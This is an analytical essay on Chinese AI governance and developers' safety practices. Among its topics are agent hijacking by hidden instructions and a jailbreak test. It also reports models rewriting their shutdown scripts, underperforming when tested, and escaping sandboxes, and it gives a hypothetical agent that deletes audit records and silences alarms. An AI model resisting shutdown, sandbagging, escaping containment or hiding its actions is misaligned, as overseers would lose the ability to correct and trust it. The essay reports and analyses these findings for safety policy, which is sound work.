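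Xi repeated the phrase about human control at the White House in September. Donald Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, and the headlines of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) sum up their positions. Someone forecasting only from the leaders' statements would expect China to be more careful than the United States.

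Statements to foreigners are weak evidence that China's leaders fear AI, though. China trails the United States by several months, so it would gain if both countries slowed down, whether or not its leaders are afraid. Xi's remarks to the Politburo and to Chinese scientists are better evidence, since he had less reason to shape them for a foreign audience.

Officials have not treated loss of control as Xi's main message either. The account of the January meeting that state media released at the time mentions only the need to "guard against related risks" (translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026). The summary of the Shanghai speech in the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) includes the phrase about human control but omits the sentence about loss of control. Summaries have to leave something out,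 though, and state media do let scientists argue for caution at length. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with "Better slow than sorry" in the headline. Xi probably worries about losing control of AI, but nothing he has said shows how much growth or influence he would give up to prevent it.

### Three kinds of control

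Control over AI can mean control over the people and companies that build it, over what a model says, or over what a model does. Beijing has a great deal of control over people and companies, and a fair amount over what models say. When AI researchers talk about loss of control, they mean losing control over what a model does.

Suppose a Chinese bank uses an AI agent, a model that can operate computers by itself, to cut its computing costs. The developer's founder comes to Beijing whenever officials call him, and the model declines to discuss the Communist Party's history. The agent finds that the bank's audit records take up a lot of storage, so it deletes them and changes a setting so that the deletion does not raise an alarm. Officials could punish the founder afterwards, but their power over him would not have stopped the agent. Nor would a filter for forbidden topics, since the agent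 wrote nothing political.

Chinese models already show this gap. Researchers at Fudan University tested how well models followed the party's ideology and rated ByteDance's Doubao-Pro the best, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). The test didn't measure whether a model would break into a computer. Moonshot has to follow Chinese content rules, but its Kimi K3 attempted the simulated attack that British and American testers set it.

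Skill at controlling what a model says could still help a little. Developers can train a model to refuse a request for malware much as they train it to refuse a political question. The Carnegie Endowment researchers add that China's internet regulator gained practice in dealing with AI companies through earlier rules on algorithms, and learned what information was useful and which interventions were technically feasible. It could use that experience to regulate what models do. But while an inspector can check a model's political answers by asking thousands of questions, checking an agent means watching it through long tasks in which every step may look harmless.

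The Chinese terms make it hard to tell which kind of control officials mean. The word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, and DigiChina's editors write that the right English translation depends on context. When Xi calls for AI to be *anquan*, he could mean that it should not hurt people, that hackers should not get into it, or that it should not disturb public order. "Controllable" is also ambiguous. Arcesati writes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The term Xi used for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is harder to read as a reference to censorship or foreign chips, which is why analysts noticed it. Even so, Arcesati was not sure that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' worry that a model may pursue aims its developers never intended.

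The policy analyst Daniel Remler thinks China's AI rules mainly serve political control. If he is right, the number of rules is poor evidence of how carefully China will handle a dangerous model. Drexel and Kelley said something similar about the rules that existed in 2023.

Four specialists who wrote about the Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, an American organisation, disagreed on whether this has changed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that people close to China's regulators defined safety in practice as security and control of information. Loss of control was "largely absent from lab priorities", although some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Developers treated safety as following government rules, which they already found burdensome. Graylin expected Chinese officials to have little interest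 in proposals about loss of control and more in joint work against people who misuse AI for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He called Xi's reference to AI safety "groundbreaking" and thought the meaning of *anquan* was beginning to widen beyond social stability to include the dangers Western researchers discuss. One leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke noted that Xi had separated risks internal to AI systems from external ones, which overlaps with the Western distinction between harm from a model's own behavior and harm from people misusing it.

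Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing Xi and the research institutes, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Together they suggest that in July 2026 the top of the party and some of its scientists were concerned, but most of the people who train models were not. Xi's interest in control can make a model safer only if those people change what they do. Some of them told Graylin that American chip restrictions make them cut corners on testing, though they also want to buy more chips.

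China's support for open-weight models is hard to reconcile with the idea that the party avoids what it cannot control. Xi asked countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" in the same speech in which he warned about loss of control. The party can punish a company for publishing a model's weights, but it can't undo the release. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, thinks Xi accepts this because popular Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

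China's tolerance of open weights may be changing. Graylin cites press reports from July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, although the heads of Chinese labs told him that nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. Arcesati could not tell whether such limits would come from fear of the models or fear that the technology would leak. China's leaders may think that today's models are too weak to threaten them, in which case they might act once the models are stronger. So far, though, the party's interest in control has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights and so giving up control of their models.

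### Warheads, a waste tank and anthrax

Nuclear weapons are an older technology that rulers had reason to fear in the hands of their own subordinates. In the early decades of the Cold War, the Soviet Union stored most of its warheads in separate depots. The special units that guarded them did not answer to the commanders of the missiles and bombers. China kept most of its warheads in a central store in the Qinling mountains, away from its missiles. As far as outsiders know, nobody in either country ever stole a warhead or fired one without orders, even when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with thousands of warheads outside Russia.

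The political scientist Peter Feaver explains such arrangements by what he calls the always/never dilemma. Leaders want their weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise. Locking warheads in a distant depot prevents a rebellious general from using them, but they may not be ready when the leader wants them. Rulers who fear a coup tend to accept weapons that take longer to ready in exchange for tighter control over their officers.

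This is the best historical evidence that an interest in control can make an authoritarian state careful, but it doesn't show that such a state is more careful than a democracy. The United States gave its first warheads to a civilian agency, moved most of them to the armed forces during the 1950s so they would be ready sooner, and then began fitting them with electronic locks. The country has not had an unauthorised nuclear launch either.

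Authoritarian states have also loosened their control of nuclear weapons under pressure. In 1962 Moscow sent four submarines towards Cuba, each carrying a nuclear torpedo. American ships dropped practice depth charges on one of them while it was out of contact with Moscow. By some crew members' accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer talked him out of it. In 2024 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that China may have begun to keep a small number of warheads on its missiles in peacetime. If so, both governments gave up some control to have weapons they could use quickly against the United States.

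Leaders face a similar dilemma with AI agents. An agent that asks for approval before every step is easier to control but much less useful, and a government that thinks it is in a race will be tempted to drop the approvals. Secure storage is the part of warhead custody that would carry over best to AI. A state could keep a model's weights in a guarded data centre and let only a few people in, which would make theft harder. But guards and depots only had to protect warheads from people, whereas an AI agent can also act on its own.

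Strict state control did not prevent a serious accident at Mayak in the Urals, where the Soviet Union made plutonium for its bombs beside a closed city that did not appear on maps. In September 1957 the cooling system on a tank of radioactive waste failed, and nobody repaired it in time. The waste dried out, heated up and exploded. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area, some of them only after a year or more, and did not tell them why. Outsiders named the accident after Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map. The Soviet government admitted to it in 1989.

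The other accident happened in April 1979 at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was making anthrax for weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note, which the supervisor did not copy into the log. The next shift started the machinery without a filter. At least 66 people downwind died. The KGB took away hospital records, and the government blamed contaminated meat until 1992.

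The party watched few programmes more closely than these two. It chose the staff, restricted their movements and could imprison anyone who talked. These methods work against disobedience, because fear of punishment can deter someone who is thinking of stealing or leaking something. Fear does much less to prevent errors, since people don't plan them and often don't know they have made one. It can even make errors worse if it discourages people from asking why a filter is missing. So tight control may protect a state better from disobedience than from mistakes.

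Democracies have the same weakness in their secret programmes, but to a lesser degree. Less than two weeks after the explosion at Mayak, a reactor that made plutonium for Britain's bomb caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the full inquiry report, and the public did not see it for three decades. But officials banned the sale of milk from nearby farms within days and published a shorter account the following month, while people living near Mayak got no such explanation.

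Neither Soviet accident endangered the party's hold on power, which may be another reason its interest in control did so little to prevent them. A ruler who cares only about staying in power has a strong reason to prevent a failure that could overthrow him, but little reason to spend money on preventing one that kills 66 people in a provincial city. Most AI accidents would be too small to overthrow him. He has even less reason to prevent harm that falls abroad. If North Korea ran a stolen model to rob foreign banks and the model did more damage than its operators intended, Kim Jong Un would be no less secure unless somebody traced the attack and retaliated.

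Leaders can also take large risks on purpose. In October 1966 China put a live nuclear warhead on a missile and flew it several hundred miles across its own territory to a test site in the desert. The test worked. Stricter control over the staff would not have made the test safer, because everyone involved was following orders.

If an AI system resisted its operators, the cause would be an error in training, which taught it behavior that nobody intended. The resistance would look like disobedience, but the party's usual methods, such as threatening careers or arresting relatives, would not work on a model. Officials would need engineers who can find the fault and are willing to admit that they built something dangerous.

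### What happens when China feels behind

The party has changed its mind before about how much control it needs over AI. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment studied Chinese AI policy since 2017 and found that leaders favour growth when they think China is technologically weak and tighten control when they think it is strong. They divide the years into four periods:

| Period | How China's leaders saw their position | Policy |
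|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment and very little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong in AI, with a growing economy | Crackdown on technology companies, and rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT and American chip controls | Softer rules and support for developers |
| Since early 2025 | Strong in AI after DeepSeek's success, but with a weak economy | Uncertain |

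The third period has the clearest example. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required everything a chatbot learned from or produced to be true and accurate, which no company could have achieved. Chinese scholars and companies objected, and by July the regulator had dropped or softened many of the strictest demands. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled her analysis of the change "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The Chinese saying behind her title uses *anquan* (security), the same word officials use to justify restrictions, so it can also justify removing them. The Strategist likewise described the party's concern with security as a straitjacket it chooses to wear and can loosen.

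A ruling party that cares only about keeping power might still build a dangerous AI system. Let p be the chance that the system escapes the party's control and ends its rule, and let r be the chance that the party loses power because it held back while a rival did not. The party does better by building whenever p is less than r. Suppose China's leaders put p at 5 percent. They build if they think China is behind and put r at 10 percent, but wait if they think it is safely ahead and put r at 2 percent. Their interest in control and the danger of the system are the same in both cases. American leaders who fear Chinese domination could reason the same way.

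The Carnegie pattern is suggestive, but it is based on only four periods in one country. Until 2025 China's confidence in its technology rose and fell with its economy, so either could have led officials to tighten and loosen the rules. Those rules were also mostly about companies and content, and officials may not treat the danger of losing control of a model the same way.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, wrote for DigiChina that Chinese decision makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, and that Beijing has talked about it more seriously as those models approach the frontier. She could not say whether the change was strategic or opportunistic, or whether action would follow. If this pattern holds, American export controls could make China's leaders feel further behind and lead them to relax the rules on the country's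 developers.

Leaders also depend on other people to tell them what p is. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) studied the systems authoritarian governments use to watch their citizens. They write that when leaders demand stability, local officials may suppress alerts and report fewer incidents, and companies selling the technology may exaggerate its reliability. The leaders then receive precise figures and "mistake measurement for knowledge". Officials also use the systems for their own purposes. In Henan province in 2022, they reportedly switched bank customers' Covid health codes to red to stop them travelling to a protest about their lost savings.

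The same thing could happen to a demand that AI stay "always under human control". Officials would want to report that the demand was being met, and a company that admitted doubts could lose permission to release a model. Suppose engineers think a system has a 16 percent chance of escaping control, and each of the three levels of management above them passes on half the figure it receives. The leaders hear 2 percent. If they put r at 10 percent, they approve a system they would have rejected at 16 percent.

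Managers in democracies distort estimates too. After the loss of Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Feynman published the discrepancy in an appendix to the presidential commission's report, where members of Congress and journalists could read it.

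Authoritarian leaders know that their subordinates mislead them, and many set up rival agencies to check on each other. In 1979 the KGB told the Soviet leadership about shoddy construction at Chernobyl, and it sent more warnings about the plant's safety in the following years. The government kept the plant running and corrected the flaw in the control rods only after the accident.

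## How China has regulated, tested and released frontier models

China has regulated chatbots since 2023, and outsiders have graded its leading developers and tested their models, so forecasters can now use evidence about AI itself as well as accident records from mines and reactors. Most of this new evidence concerns what companies publish, though, and a company can be more or less careful than its documents suggest.

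### What officials check before a release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules took effect in August 2023 and apply to any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means nearly every chatbot. The company tests the model itself or hires someone to do it, then sends the results, the test questions and its list of blocked words to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there test the model with their own questions before the CAC's headquarters decides whether to register it.

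A 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks. A company needs a blocklist of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which are kinds of political, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful content. Testers draw 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

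These tests seem to achieve their purpose. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* concludes that the censorship rules have narrowed what leading Chinese models say without stifling their answers to open-ended questions. But with a pass mark of 90 percent, a model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but not for nerve agent recipes, where one correct answer is enough to do the damage. Passing also doesn't show whether a model can break into a computer or would resist being switched off.

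Much of what frontier developers do falls outside these rules. In 2025, Chinese legal scholars and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek wrote in *Science* that the rules apply to companies providing AI services and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. So a company could publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking without any assessment, as long as it did not also offer the model to the Chinese public as a service. The leading developers do offer such services, so they register them, but the assessment covers the chatbot's answers and not what other people might do with the weights.

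The group suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people could misuse open ones. Researchers from the two companies also found the registration system opaque to the developers who must use it, according to CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025).

### Guidance on emergencies and loss of control

TC260, the national committee that writes China's main AI safety standards, issued guidelines for AI emergencies in September 2025. The guidelines cover three types of incident: harmful content, data security failures such as leaks, and cyberattacks on the AI service itself. Companies grade each incident on a four-level scale by the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to the business and the harm to society. Misinformation widespread enough to threaten national security gets the highest grade, and a mass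 leak of sensitive personal data gets the second highest. Under the guidelines, companies should train a response team, hold drills, monitor their models, suspend a service if necessary, and notify regulators of significant incidents.

AI Safety in China found that these guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and don't mention loss of control. An agent that copied itself out of a laboratory would not clearly fit any category. The reporting channel could still help with one cause of past disasters, managers or local officials hiding failures from Beijing, as happened after the 2005 Songhua River spill, but it gives the public no new way to learn of failures.

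In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that deal with dangerous models more directly than earlier guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" among the risks. Developers may commission outside safety assessments, but China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has.

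The most detailed treatment is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September. Companies and research institutes helped to write it under the CAC's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the first version, from 2024, TC260 wrote only that nobody could rule out a future AI that acquired resources, copied itself and sought power. In version 3.0, it describes cases that the industry has already reported, in which models rewrote or disabled their shutdown scripts, noticed they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or broke out of isolation and entered real computer systems to improve their scores. TC260 also warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and that people might fail to foresee or control where this leads.

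American and British safety researchers worry about the same behaviour, so the framework is good evidence that Chinese officials now use "safety" to mean more than censorship. But TC260 also uses the framework to call promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance, and it lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI's safety. The framework is also not binding. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that it is guidance that regulators can judge companies against, and that it may also help a company win its customers' trust.

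| Measure | Binding on developers? | Dangerous capabilities and loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and security assessment (2023) | Yes, for services open to the Chinese public | Almost entirely about content |
| Emergency guidelines (September 2025) | Guidance, with a channel for notifying regulators | Brief references to cyberattacks, none to loss of control |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law (October 2025) | A law, but it adds no duties for developers | General support for monitoring risks |
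| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 (February 2026) | No, it is a set of tests | Covered in the design, but only partly tested so far |
| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines rather than a statute | Covered |
| Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | No, but regulators can use it as a yardstick | Covered in detail |

So the firmest rules concern what models say, while the rules about what models can do are mostly advice.

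CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. Over the previous year, its published results had narrowed to two topics, false statements and the security of coding models. According to AI Safety in China, the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. CAICT has historically published results without naming the models, so customers cannot tell which ones failed.

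Chinese agencies can warn the public quickly when they want to. OpenClaw, a free agent program by an Austrian developer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. By late March, the national cybersecurity emergency team had described how hidden instructions on a web page could make the program leak data, and the Ministry of State Security had published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot. Posts about the manual drew more than a million views on one social network. The response was very different from the concealment of SARS, but nobody lost their career over the warnings because no Chinese official or company was to blame for OpenClaw.

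The United States has intervened more directly against a dangerous model than China has. In June 2026, the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, using export-control powers that Congress designed for another purpose. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes American policy since Anthropic's Mythos model as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and asks whether Beijing will react in the same way when a Chinese model becomes as capable. China already has a permanent system for approving models, and officials could add hacking tests to it much more easily than they could build a new system. So far, the assessment is mainly about content.

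### How Chinese and American developers compare

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute is the broadest comparison of developers. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and the Chinese safety researcher Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material available by 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. Grades range from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points).

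| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (US) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta (US) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ | D+ | Yes |
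| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D- | D | No |
| xAI (US) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

The American companies average 1.78 points and the Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one point. Anthropic and xAI differ by about two points, so knowing which American company built a model is more informative than knowing whether its builder was American or Chinese. The lowest score went to a company in a democracy with some of the strictest AI laws in the world. On existential safety, which the table leaves out, only the top three companies avoided an F, and none scored above a D+.

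A company that tests its models thoroughly but publishes nothing gets much the same grade as one that does not test them. Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba earned a C- for current harms, ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral. That category includes public benchmarks that outsiders can run. Both companies failed on risk assessment, where grades depend on what a developer discloses about its own tests. These grades could mean that Chinese companies test for dangerous capabilities without disclosing it, or that they make their chatbots polite and seldom test for more serious risks. Some indicators also reward commitments that suit Western companies, such as reporting to the G7, of which China is not a member.

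Disclosure does not excuse every shortcoming, however. In May 2024 Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed international commitments in Seoul that included publishing a safety framework by February 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found that it still had none in June 2026. Mistral, which signed the same commitments, had none either. The institute's graders told all three Chinese companies to set up a channel for whistleblowers, and described relying on government guidance as "complete passivity" towards the largest risks. Since the winter edition, DeepSeek had fallen from a D to an F and Z.ai from a D to a D-.

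American companies had also backtracked on safety. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and some cited their competitors as a reason. Its reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee.

### What tests of the models found

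Tests depend less on what developers disclose, because a tester can examine a model whether or not its developer cooperates. In an evaluation published in September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. American officials cite this figure most often.

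The number measures one weakness, which security researchers call agent hijacking. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise her email, and one message might contain a hidden order to send her password to a stranger. A secure agent ignores the order. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio does not give the underlying rate. If American models followed one hidden order in 100, a rate 12 times higher would be 12 in 100, but if they followed five, it would be 60.

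When CAISI also tried a common method of tricking models into ignoring their safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. These results show poor security rather than a tendency to escape human control, and DeepSeek has since replaced the model. The US commerce secretary presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, so the government also had a political use for it.

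Chinese testers have reported unflattering results too. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. Such an index can rise because models become more capable, even if developers are no less careful, but risk still grows when abilities improve and safeguards do not.

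DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published its findings on 25 November. The model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down in 40 percent of test runs without DeepSeek's outer filters and in 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). These filters run on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the weights and run the model themselves do not get them.

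### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

In mid-August 2026, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but announced that it would withhold the weights for two weeks, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it might be dangerous. The company normally publishes weights with few restrictions.

Z.ai had trained the model for this work by having it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Z.ai made the model by further training its existing GLM-5.2 on a larger and more varied set of tasks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent in Z.ai's own tests, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

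ExploitBench is harder because the model has to turn a flaw into a working attack on well-defended software. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor and 78.0 for Mythos 5. According to the article, Z.ai had aimed to make the model better at finding flaws and had not intended to more than double its skill at attacks. An assessment based on what the developer meant to build would have missed this increase.

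During the two weeks, selected security partners tested the full model in controlled environments while Z.ai strengthened its safeguards. The company also opened a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai offered free scans to maintainers of open-source software. Meanwhile, subscribers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service, where the company could watch for abuse and cut off an account.

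Z.ai soon published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters instead of 753 billion, under a licence that lets anyone modify it. The full model's weights were due about two weeks after the launch. In September American officials described Z.ai's newest model as open-weight, which suggests that the company had published them by then.

Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over how people used or altered the model after that. Two weeks gives the maintainers of important software time to fix the worst flaws, but many organisations take months to install a fix. Anthropic and OpenAI placed a lasting restriction on their most capable hacking models, which organisations must register to use. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with such hacking skills would help attackers, though his company also competes with Z.ai.

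Open models were also useful to defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards prevented American models from helping. A test of another Chinese model also suggests that alarm can exceed the evidence. When British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3's score came from its developer, and finding flaws does not always lead to a successful attack.

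The delay was therefore a modest precaution, and Z.ai chose its length before the partners had finished their tests. The announcement is more surprising, because owners of Chinese mines and warehouses have hidden hazards from inspectors, whereas Z.ai published its model's hazards before anyone forced it to. One reason may be that a dangerous ability can help sell an AI model, while a hazard such as methane does not help a mine attract customers.

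### DeepSeek's policy for risky models

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Five months earlier it had failed the Future of Life Institute's index partly because it had no such policy. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that before publishing any model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its hosted service. This is the right test condition given the shutdown results. DeepSeek then compares the model's ability in each area with that of other companies' models and assigns one of three levels.

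- L1 means the model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after the usual safety assessment.
- L2 means it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the closed frontier models. DeepSeek must analyse whether it approaches a danger line and apply strict safeguards, and its ethics committee must approve.
- L3 means it matches or beats the frontier models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety, which the company records internally.

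Approval for the hosted service does not count as approval to publish the weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause a release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). The company also promises to publish a model card, a short document about a model's properties and tests, with each general-purpose release. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that the company will add a technical report where appropriate.

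The levels depend on what other companies have released, which is a weakness because a model can drop a level without becoming any safer. Suppose DeepSeek used ExploitBench to measure hacking ability. L2 would start at GLM-5.3's score of 54, and L3 at Mythos 5's score of 78. A DeepSeek model that scored 60 would be at L2 and need the committee's approval. If Moonshot then published the weights of a model that scored 65, the same DeepSeek model would drop to L1.

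This makes some sense because criminals who already have the stronger model gain little from a weaker one. But if every developer followed the rule, each release would make the next one easier to approve, and the least careful company would set the standard for all. The danger lines could prevent this if they were absolute, but the policy requires that analysis only from L2 upwards. L3, the strictest level, will also rarely apply while DeepSeek is most of a year behind the frontier.

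DeepSeek would apply all of this to itself. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from its management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. Nobody outside the company has to see the recorded margin of safety. 刘 doubts that developers will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. American policies have similar faults. The Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisory group, and could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

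Other Chinese companies also changed their practices in the autumn. ByteDance created a safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. A new department shows that a company is spending money on safety, but whether the department can delay a product matters more.

MiniMax went further in December with its M4 model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that M4 could break published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken, and could escape a test environment and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and planned to offer them only to a few approved research institutions in China. The source is a state newspaper, and such claims also advertise the model's power. Still,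 removing an ability before release is a stronger step than Z.ai's two-week wait if users cannot easily train it back in.

### Whether China will keep publishing weights

DeepSeek restated its commitment to open weights in the same policy. It argues that they speed up research, support the economy and let outsiders inspect its models. Z.ai argued for open weights on defensive grounds, writing that a world with open targets "must also have an open shield".

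Chinese specialists are less united than the companies. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, think open models do not yet urgently need regulation, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They say China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track their copies, and they propose a permanent centre to do so, according to AI Safety in China. The centre would sort models into three classes by their abilities and how widely they could spread. TC260 acknowledges in Framework 3.0 that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also faults closed models, because outsiders can hardly audit safeguards that one company designs in private.

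The Chinese government had been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, and by October it had imposed export controls on AI. Concordia AI wrote that the controls were "not the end of open weight", and the releases and policies of the following weeks support that reading.

Tighter controls would have mixed effects on safety. They would make it harder for foreign criminals and North Korea to obtain a dangerous Chinese model, though North Korea could still steal one. They would also keep foreign testers from examining the model. Foreign scrutiny is one difference between China's safe airlines and its dangerous mines, and leading Chinese developers receive so much of it mainly because they release open weights. A developer that served only approved Chinese customers would be harder for outsiders to check, even if it became more careful.

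### Compliance or a late start

Much of this evidence fits two explanations. Chinese developers may treat safety as obedience to rules, so they carefully control what their models say but do little about dangers that the government doesn't test for. Or they may have started late and be improving quickly. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a company that only complies will do no more than the binding rules require.

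The first describes the years up to the summer of 2026 well. Alvin Wang Graylin heard the same from people at Chinese labs in July, and the index found little evidence of anything more. Chinese developers have also lagged much further behind American ones in safety policies than in models. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, and Meta published one in February 2025. DeepSeek followed 39 months after Anthropic and 22 months after Meta. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, so the technology gap explains only a small part of the delay.

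Events since August favour the second reading. No binding rule required Z.ai to hold back its weights, DeepSeek to commission a test of its own model or MiniMax to remove abilities from M4. Several companies made these changes within a few months, so the changes are less likely to reflect one unusual founder. All of them followed Xi's speech in July, and most followed TC260's new framework in September, so the companies may have been preparing for rules they expected to become binding. That would still be compliance, but it would make models safer if the rules addressed the right dangers.

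A few months of announcements cannot settle the matter. Better evidence would be a Chinese developer permanently withholding a finished model because of a safety test while a rival released a similar one. American companies have weakened their safety promises under competition, but they have also acted on them recently. OpenAI paused some training, and Anthropic postponed work on its next model to allow more time for safeguards.

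Forecasters using the accident record would have expected several of these findings. Chinese regulators enforce rules firmly where the leadership has a clear interest, as it does in aviation and, for AI, in political content. Safety committees and official testers answer to the people they are supposed to check. The three Chinese companies in the index had no visible channel for employees to report hazards, and CAICT doesn't name the models that fail.

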